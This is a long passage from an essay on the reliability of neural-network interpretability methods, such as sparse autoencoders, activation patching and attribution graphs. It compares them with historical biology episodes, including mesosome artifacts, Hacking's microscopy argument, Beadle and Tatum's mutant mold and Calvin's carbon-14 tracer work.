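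Mesosomes showed up in cells that Nanninga had fixed and then frozen, so freeze-fracturing could reveal them. If the unfixed frozen cells had contained any, he should have seen them. Without this comparison, not seeing mesosomes in the unfixed cells would not have been enough to show that they were absent, because the region that holds a bacterium's DNA was also hard to make out in those cells, and it certainly exists.

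Other researchers reacted to his conference talks with disbelief and sometimes open hostility. In 1971 he wrote only that "some care is needed" in interpreting mesosomes in chemically fixed cells, which was milder than his real opinion. By the late 1970s most microbiologists agreed that mesosomes were artifacts of fixation.

### How biologists decided

In 1993 the historian Nicolas Rasmussen used this episode to attack robustness, the principle that scientists should believe what several different techniques show. He pointed out that for 15 years microscopists had wrongly taken pictures from a variety of preparations as evidence for mesosomes. Nanninga himself had published a description of mesosomes in freeze-etched bacteria in 1968. Rasmussen also thought the biologists had reasoned in a circle that the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenter's regress. They needed the right answer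 to tell whether a technique worked, but they needed a working technique to find that answer.

Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, replied that the principle had worked. She argued that the evidence as a whole, from techniques that had less in common, supported the view that cells have no mesosomes. Hudson (2003), in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology*, answered Rasmussen's later criticism of philosophers who draw lessons from the history of science. In Hudson's account, microbiologists asked which way of preparing cells was reliable, rather than counting how many techniques agreed.

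Nanninga's memoir supports Hudson on one point. The inventors of freeze-fracturing had found that yeast could still grow after they froze and thawed it. This gave biologists good reason to think that freezing does little damage, and they could accept it without knowing whether mesosomes exist. So they could escape Rasmussen's circle. Culp's reply is also sound as long as scientists count techniques by what they do differently, because ten preparations that all begin with the same damaging chemical provide little more evidence than one.

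### Hacking's argument

The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the best-known defense of believing in what microscopes show in his 1981 paper "Do We See Through a Microscope?", which he reworked for his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. The book's chapter "Microscopes" describes small dots that Hacking saw in blood platelets with an electron microscope. Biologists called them dense bodies because they blocked electrons, but nobody knew what they were. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, suspected that the microscope had created them.

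To find out, Skaer mounted slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. He photographed them with the electron microscope, then stained them and photographed them with a fluorescence microscope, which detects light that the stained material gives off. The letters let him find the same part of the same cell in both pictures, and the dots were in the same places. He had expected to show that the dots were artifacts, but within five minutes he knew that they were not.

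Hacking argues that it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated physical processes produced the same false pattern again and again. Suppose each of two instruments shows a false dot at a given place one time in 100. Both will show one there once in 10,000 times if their errors are independent, but might do so once in 100 if the errors have a common cause.

Manufacturers make the grid by drawing a large version in ink, shrinking it photographically and depositing metal on the result. Microscopes of a dozen kinds then show the letters that were drawn, which gives us good reason to trust them on objects we didn't make. Hacking also stresses intervention. A biologist who injects fluid into one part of a cell, and watches the needle go in and the fluid come out, has much more reason to believe that part exists than someone who only looks.

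He doesn't think users need a correct theory of their instrument. Physicists who used the field emission microscope first thought its pictures of large molecules were essentially shadows. They later decided the pictures came from diffraction, but kept trusting them. He also admits that agreement between instruments is not conclusive.

Agreement between two microscopes doesn't show that a structure existed before the sample was prepared. Skaer's two microscopes examined the same slices, so their agreement ruled out a fault in one microscope but not earlier damage to the platelets. A second microscope would also have shown mesosomes in a fixed bacterium, because the folded membranes were really there after fixation. Nanninga had to change the preparation to expose the mistake.

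### Five retractions from one program

Instruments can also share a mistake if their users process the data with the same software. Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute used X-ray crystallography to work out the structures of proteins that carry molecules across cell membranes. In 2006, Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Zurich published a very different structure for a related protein.

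Chang found that a program in his laboratory had swapped two columns of data. The columns held the brightness of paired spots, and crystallographers use the slight difference within each pair to tell a molecule from its mirror image. The group had therefore fitted its models to mirror-image maps. The direction in which the protein's helices turned would have revealed the mistake, but the maps were too blurred to show it. In December 2006 the group began to retract five papers.

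The wrong models had still fitted the data reasonably well. The group explained that it had modeled several copies of each molecule at once, which leaves more numbers to adjust. The same program had processed the data for all of the group's structures, so their agreement with one another was little evidence that they were right. Some biochemists had trouble publishing results that conflicted with the models.

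### Synthetic data with known features

A sparse autoencoder is also a fitted model, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether one that fits well has found the right features. The researchers made artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they knew the correct features in advance, just as the makers of the metal grid knew what was on it. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. To help the autoencoders, they gave them dictionaries of exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active at a time.

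The researchers tested TopK and three other designs. BatchTopK keeps a fixed average number of entries over a batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of several sizes. The researchers counted a feature as recovered if some entry had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it, meaning the two directions were within about 37 degrees of each other.

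When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK found three out of 3,200. In a more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7–9%, or roughly 220 to 290, nearly all of them among the most common.

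This is strong evidence that a good reconstruction does not imply the right features. The failures in the equal-frequency test can't be due to a lack of information in the data, because TopK succeeded on the same data. The results are weaker evidence about how many features autoencoders miss in real models. The researchers say that more realistic data would only be harder, since the features in their data occurred independently of one another. But their activations were also unusually crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions, while the autoencoders they trained on a real model typically used one entry for every 14. Nobody knows how many features are really active at once in a language model, so the real task could be easier in this respect.

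### Partly random dictionaries

The same researchers then turned to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, where nobody knows the right features. They compared trained dictionaries with three kinds that they had prevented from learning fully:

- **Frozen decoder.** The dictionary's directions are random and never change. The autoencoder can still learn when to use each one.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that detect each entry are random and never change. The autoencoder can learn only the direction that goes with each entry and the level at which it becomes active.
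- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They chose the soft-frozen version after watching an ordinary autoencoder train. After 5% of its training, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved.

One test, automated interpretability, works like the detection test that Tigges and colleagues used on neurons. One copy of the language model GPT-4o mini described an entry, and a second copy used the description to sort 50 passages that activated the entry from 50 that did not. The second copy was right 87% of the time for the best of the partly random dictionaries and 90% for the trained one.

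In sparse probing, the researchers picked the one entry that best matched a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measured how accurately it classified texts. Random guessing would score 0.5. In causal editing, they copied some entries' strengths from a run on "Tokyo" into a run on "Paris". A good edit makes the model put Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The table shows the BatchTopK design's average scores over three runs.

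| Dictionary | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary compares 0.69 with 0.72 for probing and 0.73 with 0.72 for editing, but these near-ties come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained dictionary on every measure. Across the two language models and all the settings, trained dictionaries were significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing in 20 of 30, and they explained more of the variance in all 30.

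The soft-frozen dictionary is also not fully random. Its directions can turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to raise their cosine similarity with a feature from about zero to 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen dictionary could have learned a lot about the model's features. The paper calculates that a random direction has practically no chance of starting within 37 degrees of a given feature, but this leaves out partial matches. Even under the strictest limit tested, which required each direction to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, a direction could reach a similarity of about 0.31 with a feature.

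The frozen encoder is a fairer test of whether random entries look meaningful, because random weights determine which passages activate them most. Only about 30% of its entries scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability. The score therefore partly separates learned entries from random ones, although 30% is still a lot for entries not trained to detect anything.

The results for sparse probing are more worrying. The researchers point out that among 73,728 entries, some are bound to match a concept by luck. Anyone who reports a sentiment feature in a dictionary should therefore also report how good a match a random dictionary would have provided. The paper recommends training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing them test by test. It presents its results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

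### Random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the model instead of the dictionary. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size. These randomized models have learned nothing and can't predict text. They then trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and asked a language model to describe a sample of their dictionary entries.

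They scored each description by marking words in a text and asking the language model whether those words had activated the entry. In many settings, particularly in the larger models, descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. In the smallest models the trained versions did better, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

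Heap and colleagues included a control in which they gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it occurred, so nothing consistent about the text reached the model. The scores fell almost to chance. If autoencoders invented readable features out of nothing, they should have done so here too. The control therefore weakens the comparison with the mesosome, because the tool did not show the same thing whatever the specimen.

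A likely explanation is that a random network preserves some of the structure of its input. Most words are rare, so text is already sparse. A random network that receives the same list of numbers each time "serendipitous" appears will tend to produce similar activations, and an autoencoder can find them. Heap and colleagues use small simulations to show that this is plausible, but don't claim to have established the mechanism.

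If this is right, the entries correctly pick out something in the text, and the mistake would be to conclude that the model had learned it. That makes them different from mesosomes, which were false structures. But even mesosomes can carry information if biologists interpret them properly. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports that mesosome-like structures were common in bacteria treated with a growth-inhibiting compound, but not in untreated ones. Although fixation produces the structures, their number seems to reflect real changes in the membrane.

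Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not show. In trained models, entries from later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, entries tended to respond to one word or a few, even in the later layers. Measuring this range is a useful addition to the scores, but it is only a rough guide to abstraction, because an entry that responds to many unrelated words would also do well.

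### Controlling false discoveries

If a researcher tests 32,768 entries for a link with some label, and accepts any result that would happen by chance at most 5% of the time, about 1,600 entries will pass even if none has a real link. A standard way to deal with these lucky matches is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the accepted results.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs. A knockoff is a fake version of an entry's activations, which a program generates to have the same correlations with the other entries but no link of its own to the label. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active entries from a dictionary for a small Pythia model, made a knockoff of each, and trained a classifier on all of them to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. He then calculated for each entry

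*W* = |weight on the entry| − |weight on its knockoff|

If an entry has nothing to add about sentiment, *W* is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. The method accepts entries with *W* at or above a threshold *t*, and chooses the smallest *t* for which

(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1

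The threshold was 0.158, and 129 entries passed. At most 11 entries can have had a *W* of −0.158 or less, because the ratio had to stay below 0.1. If the assumptions hold, on average no more than about 13 of the 129 should be false discoveries.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the entries carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second goes too far. An entry for French could be real and have nothing to do with film reviews. The method can also reject an entry because another one carries the same information. Its guarantee depends on the distribution of the activations, which Enkhbayar approximates with a bell curve. Most entries are inactive most of the time, so their actual distribution is very different.

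More importantly, knockoffs address only chance associations. An entry in a random model that responds to the word "terrible" has a real association with negative reviews, so it should pass the knockoff test. Researchers still need to compare a trained model with a random one to find out whether the trained model learned the feature.

### Whether the instruments are independent enough

For Hacking's argument to work in interpretability, researchers need methods that are unlikely to share the same error. Two sparse autoencoders don't qualify, even if their designs differ, because both rely on the assumption of sparsity. Automated interpretability adds another shared source of error when the same language model writes the descriptions and judges them. As with Chang's structures, results may agree because the methods used to produce them share a component.

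Researchers can intervene more precisely than most biologists, because they can change any number inside a network exactly. But in the editing test, a program searched for entries that would produce the desired change. A partly random dictionary can pass such a test if some combination of its entries happens to carry the right information. Passing is therefore less convincing than Hacking's injection, in which the biologist chooses one part of the cell in advance.

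Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has a single correct division into parts. A biologist can study an organ, a cell or a molecule without calling one of them the true unit, and they argue that researchers should likewise judge a division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. If so, two methods could disagree about a model's features without either being wrong. Researchers would still need random baselines, because a division that predicts a model's behavior no better than a random one deserves less standing than one that predicts it better.

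On present evidence, interpretability does not have instruments independent enough to justify trusting dictionary entries as a class. The evidence is stronger for a few well-studied neurons, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1, where photographs, weights and a handmade copy all support the same reading. A misleading set of photographs could not have produced the pattern in the weights. Researchers would need this kind of agreement for a large random sample of a dictionary's entries, including those that look dull or confusing, before trusting the dictionary as a whole.

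## Activation patching, compared with mutation by X-rays

A network can represent a feature without using it. To find out what a model uses, researchers change something inside it and measure what happens to the output. Activation patching, a standard way to do this, copies an activation from one run of a model into another. The method is more like a 1941 genetics experiment than a microscope. In that experiment, George Beadle and Edward Tatum damaged a bread mold with X-rays and then looked for nutrients that would let it grow again. Interpretability researchers seldom mention this precedent, although some of their vocabulary fits it. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, describes patching as a "transplant" and discusses how to select the "donor".

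### How to patch an activation

A researcher starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. A common example begins "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and should continue with "Mary". This is the clean prompt. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the sentence should continue with "John", and this version is the corrupted prompt. The researcher then runs the model three times:

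1. Run it on the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as a layer's output at the last word, with the saved one. The model calculates everything after that point as usual.

To score the result, researchers often use logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. They subtract the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary" in each run, and calculate

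score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run, the score is 4.5/6, or 0.75, so patching this one activation restores three quarters of the original preference for "Mary". A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the preference completely. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1.

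Using the difference between the two names' logits removes effects that the researcher doesn't care about. A patch that raises both logits equally, for example, leaves the score at 0. The score still depends on the choice of measure. If "Mary" and "John" were the only possible answers, the same three runs would give "Mary" probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 82%, and a score based on those probabilities would be 0.85 instead of 0.75.

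The corrupted prompt matters even more because, as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out, it essentially defines the task. In both sentences about the store, the next word should be a name. Any activation that only signals that a name comes next is therefore the same in both runs, and copying it has no effect, even though the model could not do the task without it.

### Restoring, corrupting and deleting

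Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. This tests whether the model can still produce the right answer without the clean activation, whereas restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to bring the right answer back.

The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose two components, A and B, both carry the information about who gave the drink, and a later layer uses them in one of two ways.

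| The later layer needs | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Answer stays wrong | Answer becomes wrong |
| Either A or B | Answer becomes right | Answer stays right |

A researcher would miss A in the first case by only restoring activations, and in the second by only corrupting them. Papers often blur this distinction. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) restores clean activations to identify components that are "causally necessary", but A would pass that test in the second case without being necessary.

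Ablation, which means deleting a component, tests something different. Researchers usually set the component's output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every prompt, and later layers depend on that constant. Setting that output to zero could ruin the answer, and a researcher might conclude that the neuron helps keep track of names. Patching would show that it doesn't, because the neuron's activation is the same in both runs.

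### Why the microscope is the wrong model

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides interpretability methods into those that observe a network and those that alter it, and patching belongs to the second group. A microscope ideally shows a specimen as it was before anyone looked, whereas a patched run mixes two runs into one that the model would not normally produce. A researcher can also learn that a layer scores 0.75 without learning anything about what its activation represents. Biologists do intervene on cells under a microscope, as in Hacking's example of an injection, but patching corresponds to the injection rather than to the microscope.

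*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) calls its version of activation patching "causal tracing", a name that suggests a different instrument, the radioactive tracer. A biochemist gives an organism labeled atoms and follows them through its ordinary chemistry, disturbing that chemistry as little as possible. Patching disturbs the model's run on purpose and adds no label to follow.

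Researchers often plot the scores on a grid of layers and word positions, where every square comes from a separate run. High scores may form a trail from the subject of a sentence to the answer, which can look like a route. Two neighboring high scores show that restoring either activation helps, but not that information passed from one to the other.

### Transplanted eyes and hungry mold

Genetics offers a better comparison. Before he worked on mold, Beadle transplanted eyes between fruit fly larvae with Boris Ephrussi. His Nobel lecture, *Genes and chemical reactions in Neurospora* (Beadle, 1958), describes two mutants, vermilion and cinnabar, that both lacked the normal brown eye pigment. A vermilion eye grown in a cinnabar larva became normal, but a cinnabar eye grown in a vermilion larva stayed cinnabar.

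Beadle and Ephrussi were puzzled at first, but then proposed that flies make the brown pigment by turning one substance into another in a series of steps. Vermilion flies could not make the first substance, and cinnabar flies could not turn the first into the second. A vermilion eye in a cinnabar larva therefore got the first substance from its host and completed the remaining steps itself. A cinnabar eye in a vermilion larva could not make the pigment, because it needed the second substance and its host had none. Beadle and Ephrussi had worked out the order of two hidden steps by moving tissue from one animal to another, which is very close to copying an activation from one run to another.

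Identifying the substances was slow, so Beadle and Tatum decided to start from known chemicals and look for mutations that affected them. This also avoided two problems described in *Genetic Control of Biochemical Reactions in Neurospora* (1941): geneticists who started from known inherited traits could study only mutations that the organism survived, and many visible traits depended on chemistry too complicated to analyze. Beadle and Tatum could keep a mutant mold alive by feeding it whatever it could no longer make.

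Beadle and Tatum chose the mold *Neurospora*, which can live on sugar, salts and the vitamin biotin, and makes its other vitamins and amino acids itself. They irradiated spores, crossed them with normal mold and grew each offspring on a rich medium, then moved a sample of each to a minimal medium. Any strain that stopped growing there had lost the ability to make a nutrient it needed, and they identified which one by adding nutrients. Beadle worried that a long run of failures would discourage them, so they prepared more than a thousand cultures before testing any. The 299th needed vitamin B6 and the 1,085th needed vitamin B1. When they crossed these mutants with normal mold, half of the spores in each sac inherited the defect, as expected if a single gene was responsible.

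Later work located the broken step more precisely. Srb and Horowitz (1944), in *The ornithine cycle in Neurospora and its genetic control*, studied mutants that needed the amino acid arginine. The mold makes ornithine, turns it into citrulline, and turns citrulline into arginine. Adding one of these compounds should restore growth only if it comes after the broken step. The table shows this expected pattern and the number of genes that *Biochemical Genetics of Neurospora* (Tatum and Beadle, 1945) lists for each step.

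| The mutant cannot | Fed ornithine | Fed citrulline | Fed arginine | Known genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make ornithine | Grows | Grows | Grows | 4 |
| Turn ornithine into citrulline | Does not grow | Grows | Grows | 2 |
| Turn citrulline into arginine | Does not grow | Does not grow | Grows | 1 |

In this comparison, the mutation corresponds to deleting a component, and the nutrient to restoring a clean activation. Arginine rescues every mutant in the table, so growth on arginine can't by itself show which step is broken. The evidence comes from the whole pattern of which nutrients rescue each mutant and which don't. In patching, the equivalent of arginine is the last layer's activation at the final word. Restoring it always restores the answer completely, because the model calculates its answer from that activation.

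Activation patching differs from X-ray mutation in several ways. X-rays hit genes at random, and the damage passes to the next generation, whereas a researcher chooses exactly what to patch, and the change lasts for one run. Most patching experiments damage the prompt and leave the model's components intact. Citrulline is the same substance in every mold, but an activation is a long list of numbers that may carry many kinds of information at once.

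### What physics contributed

The X-ray tube came from physics. *Technology in scientific practice* (Komel, 2023) reports that a physicist, Harry Clark, and a zoologist, Morden Brown, had modified the one Beadle and Tatum used at Stanford. The geneticist Hermann Muller had the idea of using X-rays on genes. In the 1920s he measured how often a certain type of lethal mutation appeared in fruit flies, and found that 24 minutes of radiation raised the rate from 0.083% to 7.96%, almost a hundredfold.

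Nearly everything else came from genetics, including a mold with known chromosomes and the crosses that tested for single genes. Chemists supplied pure vitamins. Beadle remarked that the experiment would have been impossible even a year earlier, because nobody could have provided enough biotin. The X-rays were less essential, since Srb and Horowitz mention ultraviolet light as an alternative. X-rays only did damage in this experiment, whereas Rosalind Franklin used them about a decade later to make a picture of DNA.

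This history is hard to fit into Dyson's division. The experiment needed a new tool, but Beadle insisted that the idea linking each gene to one enzyme "was clearly responsible for the new approach", and not the other way around. He and Tatum had no doubt that they would find the mutants they wanted.

Komel points out that they also assumed X-rays alter individual genes, although Muller and others had already found that X-rays can move whole pieces of chromosome. The crosses were a good check, but they could not rule out a small deletion that removed two neighboring genes, because the mold would usually inherit both losses together. Patching an entire layer has the same problem, since the layer may have several functions.

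### Where a model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues used patching to find where a language model recalls facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its subject. They then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back.

In GPT-2 XL, the noise reduced the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring only the layer 15 activation at the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points, nearly half. Activations at the end of the prompt also had large effects, unsurprisingly, because they lead directly to the answer. The effect in the middle layers, well before the model has to answer, was a new discovery.

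The researchers then separated the contributions of the two types of layer. At the subject's last token, restoring the output of the layers that contain neurons recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They also froze the neuron layers at this token in their corrupted state and restored clean activations again. Restoring an activation in the lowest layers now had little effect, but restoring one in the higher layers still worked. This matches the arginine mutants, where a compound helps only if it enters after the broken step. The frozen-layer test is better evidence than the original grid of scores because it shows that the information had to pass through the neuron layers in between.

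Meng and colleagues used these results to develop an editing method called ROME, which replaces a fact by changing the weights of one neuron layer. It can make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, for example. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But retraining a single layer in the usual way achieved 99.6%, so this success rate is little evidence of where the original fact was. They relied more on a harder test of whether an edit carried over to rephrased questions without changing unrelated facts.

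### Why the best place to edit may be elsewhere

If patching finds where a model stores a fact, it should also show where to edit that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-J, a 28-layer language model, using 652 facts that the model already got right. Patching pointed to different layers for different facts, and many of these layers were outside the range that editing methods normally change. The researchers edited each fact at several layers and compared the success of each edit with the patching score at the same layer.

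The patching scores did not predict how well the edits succeeded. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between score and success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching score raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures exaggerate the failure a little. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for patching to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across these methods and tasks, the choice of layer explained much less, 58.5% on average, and patching scores still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The finding therefore doesn't depend on ROME almost always succeeding.

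A likely reason is that each layer adds its output to a running total, so an edit in one layer can override what another layer contributed. Hase and colleagues write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any given fact. Arginine mutants make the result less surprising, because arginine restores their growth no matter which step is broken. The best place to intervene can therefore be far from the fault.

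Patching can therefore be right about where a run carries information and still be a poor guide to changing that information. Researchers still use it to choose which layers to edit, but some now check the choice directly. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the factual recall experiment on Gemma 2 2B and uses the results to pick layers 3 to 10 for editing. It also compares eight possible ranges of layers by editing the same 1,000 facts in each.

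### Backup components

The sentence about John and Mary comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which used patching and related methods to explain how GPT-2 Small picks the right name. The model's attention layers are made up of 144 separate units called heads, and the explanation involves 26 of them, in seven classes. In outline, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 then signal which name to ignore, mostly by its position in the sentence, and "name-mover" heads copy the other name to the output.

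Wang and colleagues judged their explanation by three standards. A faithful circuit performs about as well alone as the whole model does. A complete one leaves out nothing important, and a minimal one contains nothing unnecessary. The tests supported their explanation but revealed gaps in it. Even a perfect account of how the model finds the right name might not explain its mistakes, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small gets about one in five of these sentences wrong.

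One of the seven classes consists of backup heads, which do little in an ordinary run but take over much of the copying when a researcher deletes the main name-mover heads. They can make an important component look useless when it is deleted. Suppose a head normally contributes 2 of a total logit difference of 3, and deleting it causes a backup to add 1.8. The difference falls only to 2.8, so someone who relied on deletion would estimate the head's contribution at 0.2.

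Tatum and Beadle saw something similar in their mutants. Some began to grow without the missing nutrient after a long delay, although their genes had not changed. Others needed a particular nutrient only above 28°C. Tatum and Beadle suggested that the mold might have more than one way of making the same substance, and that the mutation had disabled only one of them.

The obvious remedy is to delete components in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads, and pairs may not be enough, because a backup may itself have a backup. Researchers can avoid some of this work by measuring what a head adds to the output in an ordinary run, where no deletion has triggered a backup.

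### Patches that create unnatural states

A patched run can also contain combinations of activations that no prompt would produce. The noise that Meng and colleagues added to their prompts causes this problem even before patching, although they got similar results with different kinds of noise. Swapping one name for another is safer because the model receives an ordinary sentence, but later layers in the patched run still process a mixture of activations from both sentences.

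The risk is greater when researchers patch only part of an activation, such as its component in one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes an illusion that can result. A hypothetical activation with two numbers shows how it works. The first is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but nothing later in the model uses it. The second would change the answer if it varied, but it is always 0.

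| Run | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted | −1 | 0 |
| Patched along the diagonal | 0 | 1 |
| Patched completely | 1 | 0 |

Now suppose a researcher patches only the diagonal direction, along which both numbers rise equally. The clean and corrupted activations differ along this direction, and copying the difference adds 1 to both numbers. The second number becomes 1, which never happens in an ordinary run, and the answer changes. The researcher might conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction to choose the name, although it doesn't use this activation for that.

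Patching the complete activation has no effect (last row of the table), so a large effect from patching part of it should make the researcher suspicious. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) takes other precautions. It chooses directions that are as independent of one another as possible, rather than those with the largest patching effects, and it patches the running total that all the layers share. These choices make the illusion less likely, but they don't rule it out.

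Supplying nutrients could mislead biologists in a similar way. One of Tatum and Beadle's mutants could not make the amino acid tryptophan on its own, but could when given indole, a simpler compound. Molecule for molecule, indole restored growth more effectively than tryptophan itself. The mold apparently destroyed supplied tryptophan faster than tryptophan it had made. A supplied substance that restores growth may therefore behave differently from the same substance made inside a healthy mold.

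### How reliable the method is now

The textbook chapter *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that patching lets researchers make "definitive causal claims". This is true only of the narrow claim that a particular change to a particular run altered the output, which researchers can verify because a computer can repeat the run exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) includes a control in which patching nothing must reproduce the original probability exactly. But the paper also argues that a component must be causally involved in a behavior if replacing its activation changes that behavior. The diagonal patch is a counterexample when the component is a direction and the behavior is what the model ordinarily does.

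Each patch needs its own run, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes. For a 20-token prompt, testing every layer of GPT-2 XL at every position takes 960 runs, and testing every neuron takes more than six million. Many researchers therefore use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together from how the output would respond to a tiny change in each activation. This adds another source of error, because the estimate is wrong when the output doesn't change linearly with the activation. For example, if the output is the square of an activation and a patch raises the activation from 1 to 3, the output rises by 8, but the method predicts a rise of 4.

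*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a way to diagnose such errors and a second-order correction that accounts for the curvature of the response. In this example, the correction would add the missing 4. Real networks are more complicated than this example, so it is safest to use the quick method to find candidates and then patch the most promising ones exactly.

More runs won't help if researchers patch the wrong units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks don't naturally divide into neurons, attention heads or layers. A single head can do several unrelated jobs, and some representations may extend over several layers. Patching a head can show that it matters, but not whether it is a sensible unit to study.

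A successful patch also doesn't show what information it carried. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) addresses this by building patches from a theory instead of copying them from a clean run. According to the theory, a model represents a sentence by recording which item fills which role. In OLMo-2-13B, an open language model, the artificial patches restored answers almost exactly as well as real ones across layers and 14 positions in the prompt. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary patch provides, because the result could have contradicted the theory. Fruit fly researchers took a similar step when they identified kynurenine as the substance vermilion flies lacked, several years after the eye transplants had shown that it must exist.

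## Attribution graphs, compared with radioactive tracers

Activation patching tests one suspected step at a time. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method meant to show all the important steps behind a single output at once. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to the output and how strongly each influenced the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and Lindsey and colleagues used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

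Attribution graphs have more in common with radioactive tracers than with wiring diagrams of the brain, which Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to. Biochemists use tracers to find out what an organism turns a substance into, and in what order. In the 1940s and 1950s, Melvin Calvin and Andrew Benson used one to follow carbon through photosynthesis.

### Following carbon through algae

Chemists knew that plants and algae turn carbon dioxide into sugar long before they knew the steps in between, because a cell uses up the intermediates within seconds and contains many other carbon compounds. In 1940 Martin Kamen and Samuel Ruben, at the University of California, Berkeley, discovered carbon-14. It behaves almost exactly like ordinary carbon in chemical reactions, but it is radioactive, so a chemist can tell newly absorbed carbon from carbon that was already there.

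Calvin and Benson's group, also at Berkeley, kept algae in a thin flask under bright light and gave them carbon dioxide containing carbon-14. After a measured time they drained the algae into hot alcohol, which stopped the reactions. They separated the compounds by paper chromatography, the technique Chargaff used on the bases of DNA, and laid the paper against X-ray film. Each radioactive compound left a dark spot on the film.

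After a minute of photosynthesis, many compounds were radioactive, and the film showed little about the order in which they formed. After about five seconds, most of the radioactivity was in one compound, phosphoglyceric acid. As runs get shorter, the first product's share of the radioactivity should grow and any later product's share should shrink towards zero. The group could therefore work out the order by comparing runs of different lengths.

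The tracer did not directly show what the carbon dioxide combined with. It combines with a five-carbon sugar, which then splits into two molecules of phosphoglyceric acid. The group had looked for a two-carbon partner because phosphoglyceric acid has three carbon atoms. They got an important clue by disturbing the process. When they switched off the light, phosphoglyceric acid built up and the five-carbon sugar ran down. When they cut off the carbon dioxide, the opposite happened. Both results are expected if carbon dioxide turns the sugar into phosphoglyceric acid and the cell needs light to turn the acid back into the sugar.

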